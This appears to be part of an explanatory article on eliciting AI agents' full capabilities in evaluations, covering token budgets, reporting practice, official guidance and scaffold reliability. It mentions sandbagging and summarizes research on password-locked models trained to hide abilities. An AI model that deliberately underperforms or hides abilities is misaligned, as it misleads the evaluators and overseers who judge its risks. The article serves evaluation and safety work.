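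Suppose the agent scores 84.5% on single cases with half the budget and 86.0% with all of it. Dividing the 1.5-point gain by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives growth of about 5 points per tenfold increase in budget, so the retailer should raise the budget or describe 86% as a lower limit. If another doubling raises the score only to 86.2%, growth falls to about 0.7 points per tenfold increase and the curve is nearly flat. Even if the agent works through each of the 20 lists five times, that 0.2-point gain is only 4 decisions out of 2,000, so the retailer shouldn't rely heavily on the exact threshold.

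McFadyen and colleagues point out that limits on time or on the number of turns can stop a score from rising, so a flat curve doesn't always mean that the agent has done all it can. The retailer should therefore record why each attempt ended. It should also test every condition over the same range of budgets, because support can use tokens. With one case per call, the agent has to read the policy 20 times for each list, and on a small budget this extra reading might cancel out the benefit.

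### What to report

In the first pattern, the retailer could report its main result as "The agent decided 61% of cases correctly when it received them in lists of 20, and 86% when it received one case per call with a record of its earlier decisions." If the cost per list rose from $0.60 to $1.55, the support produced five more correct decisions per list for an extra $0.95, or 19 cents each. Readers can then judge whether that is cheaper than correcting the mistakes. ARC Prize similarly publishes two labelled scores.

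The report should also give the results from the other conditions, along with the model version, provider, reasoning effort, scaffold and limits on tokens, turns and time. It should state how many attempts the agent made at each case and how the retailer combined them. The retailer should calculate the margin of error by treating each list, not each case, as one independent observation, because a single mistake in the record can cause several wrong decisions.

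Readers also need to know what didn't work. The International Network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, why they changed it and what effect it had. METR wants a written explanation of every attempt on the final tasks that fell short of the best possible score. It also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Evaluators can't prove that no such way exists, but other teams can test the declaration by looking for one.

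### Where official guidance differs

Organisations that publish guidance on elicitation use elicitation for different purposes, and the UK's AI Security Institute is mainly concerned about underestimating danger. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that covers choosing a baseline, deciding on the type of analysis, running a pilot study and keeping test data out of development. The institute's researchers report negative as well as positive results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. They also consider how much skill, expertise and computing power different attackers would have. If only a specialist could build a support, the results might show a danger from a foreign government but not from an amateur.

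The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet some of their legal obligations. Its text appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Developers who sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their full risk assessments. Their methods must at least match what relevant attackers could do, as well as the scaffolds and tools the model is likely to have in ordinary use. They must also limit the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

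The code leaves a lot to the developer's judgement because it doesn't set a token budget or give criteria for when elicitation is good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of how developers have reported adapting the amount of computation, such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and several attempts per task in weapons-related tests.

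In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with preliminary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It is meant for organisations that buy and use AI as well as those that develop it. The security news site DCOD reports in *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) that the draft's examples include a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent. A fixed limit prevents a model from winning a comparison simply by using far more computation.

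That makes sense for a buyer choosing between two products at a similar price, but not for an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, about a hundred times as many as in the NIST example. The comparison is rough because the NIST example uses weighted tokens. A buyer and a safety evaluator could both follow sound advice and report very different scores for the same model.

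The International Network, which builds on the NIST draft, offers a way to reconcile the two aims. It says evaluators should always score answers the same way, but need to keep prompts and settings the same only if the purpose of the test requires it. An evaluator who wants to know the most each model can do may give each one a different prompt. The network's guidance does not cover agent evaluations, though the network says many of the practices apply to them.

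Neither the network nor METR asks for a control like the irrelevant rules in the refund example. An evaluator needs such a control to explain why a score rose. It matters less if the only aim is to find the highest score a model can reach, because any legitimate change that raises the score will do.

### Testing the methods on a known ability

When several supports fail, an evaluator can't be sure whether the model lacks the ability or the supports are poor. *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) avoids this problem by using models whose abilities the researchers already knew. They trained the models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. They trained some of the models with a new method based on circuit-breaking, which made the ability harder to recover.

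On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning (further training) recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods also seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

This ranking may not apply to failures caused by load. The researchers had used training to hide the abilities, so it makes sense that more training could bring them back. However, nobody has trained the refund agent to mix up its cases. Giving it one case at a time removes a likely cause of the mistakes without changing the model, whereas fine-tuning it on refund cases might teach it the policy.

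A finding more relevant to load is that prompting worked for the circuit-broken models on one type of task but not the other, although the models had the ability in both cases. A failed elicitation attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a method that has worked on one kind of test may fail on another.

Evaluators can also test supports on cases that the agent is known to decide correctly when given one at a time, selected as Li and colleagues selected their questions. If putting these cases into lists of 20 lowers the score, the retailer can check whether each support restores it. If a support doesn't help here, the retailer would learn very little from its failure on harder cases. Similarly, METR suggests running the whole evaluation on a model with a password-locked ability to see whether the final score reveals that ability.

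### Why one scaffold isn't enough

The retailer will use the agent in one scaffold, so it can test the agent in that scaffold and report the result. A researcher who wants to say which model applies policies best has a harder problem, because the ranking may change with the scaffold.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this problem is on existing leaderboards. Its main data came from about 30,000 attempts at nine benchmarks, including one in which agents handle requests from airline customers. The analysis used generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that divides the variation in scores between its sources. Reliability here is the share of that variation, from 0 to 1, that reflects the differences the evaluator wants to measure.

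Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. So a leaderboard can be very good at identifying the best complete system without reliably identifying the best model.

In simplified notation, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. T is the variation due to some models doing relatively better on certain tasks, and S is the variation due to some models doing relatively better with certain scaffolds. E is the remaining variation. The number of tasks is t, and the number of scaffolds is s. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × s) but leaves S/s unchanged.

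Suppose M is 1, T is 2, S is 1 and E is 3.3, and an evaluator can make 60 attempts per model. Running 60 tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.48, and even an unlimited number of tasks would raise this only to 0.50. Running 15 tasks in each of four scaffolds takes the same number of attempts and gives 0.70.

The same limit applies to the leaderboards. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.10 on each of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

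They also estimated how closely two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, but they are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the plausible range is 0.004 to 0.577. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that scaffolds matter equally on every benchmark, and may need a small trial with several scaffolds before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget.

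Varying the tasks also helps. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of rankings of general ability on agent tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75. By the same reasoning, a researcher who wants to compare how well models apply policies in general would probably learn more from a few cases under each of several policies than from hundreds under the retailer's 60 rules. The supports need to vary too, because giving a model one case per call may help it a great deal in a scaffold that discards old messages but hardly at all in one that keeps them.
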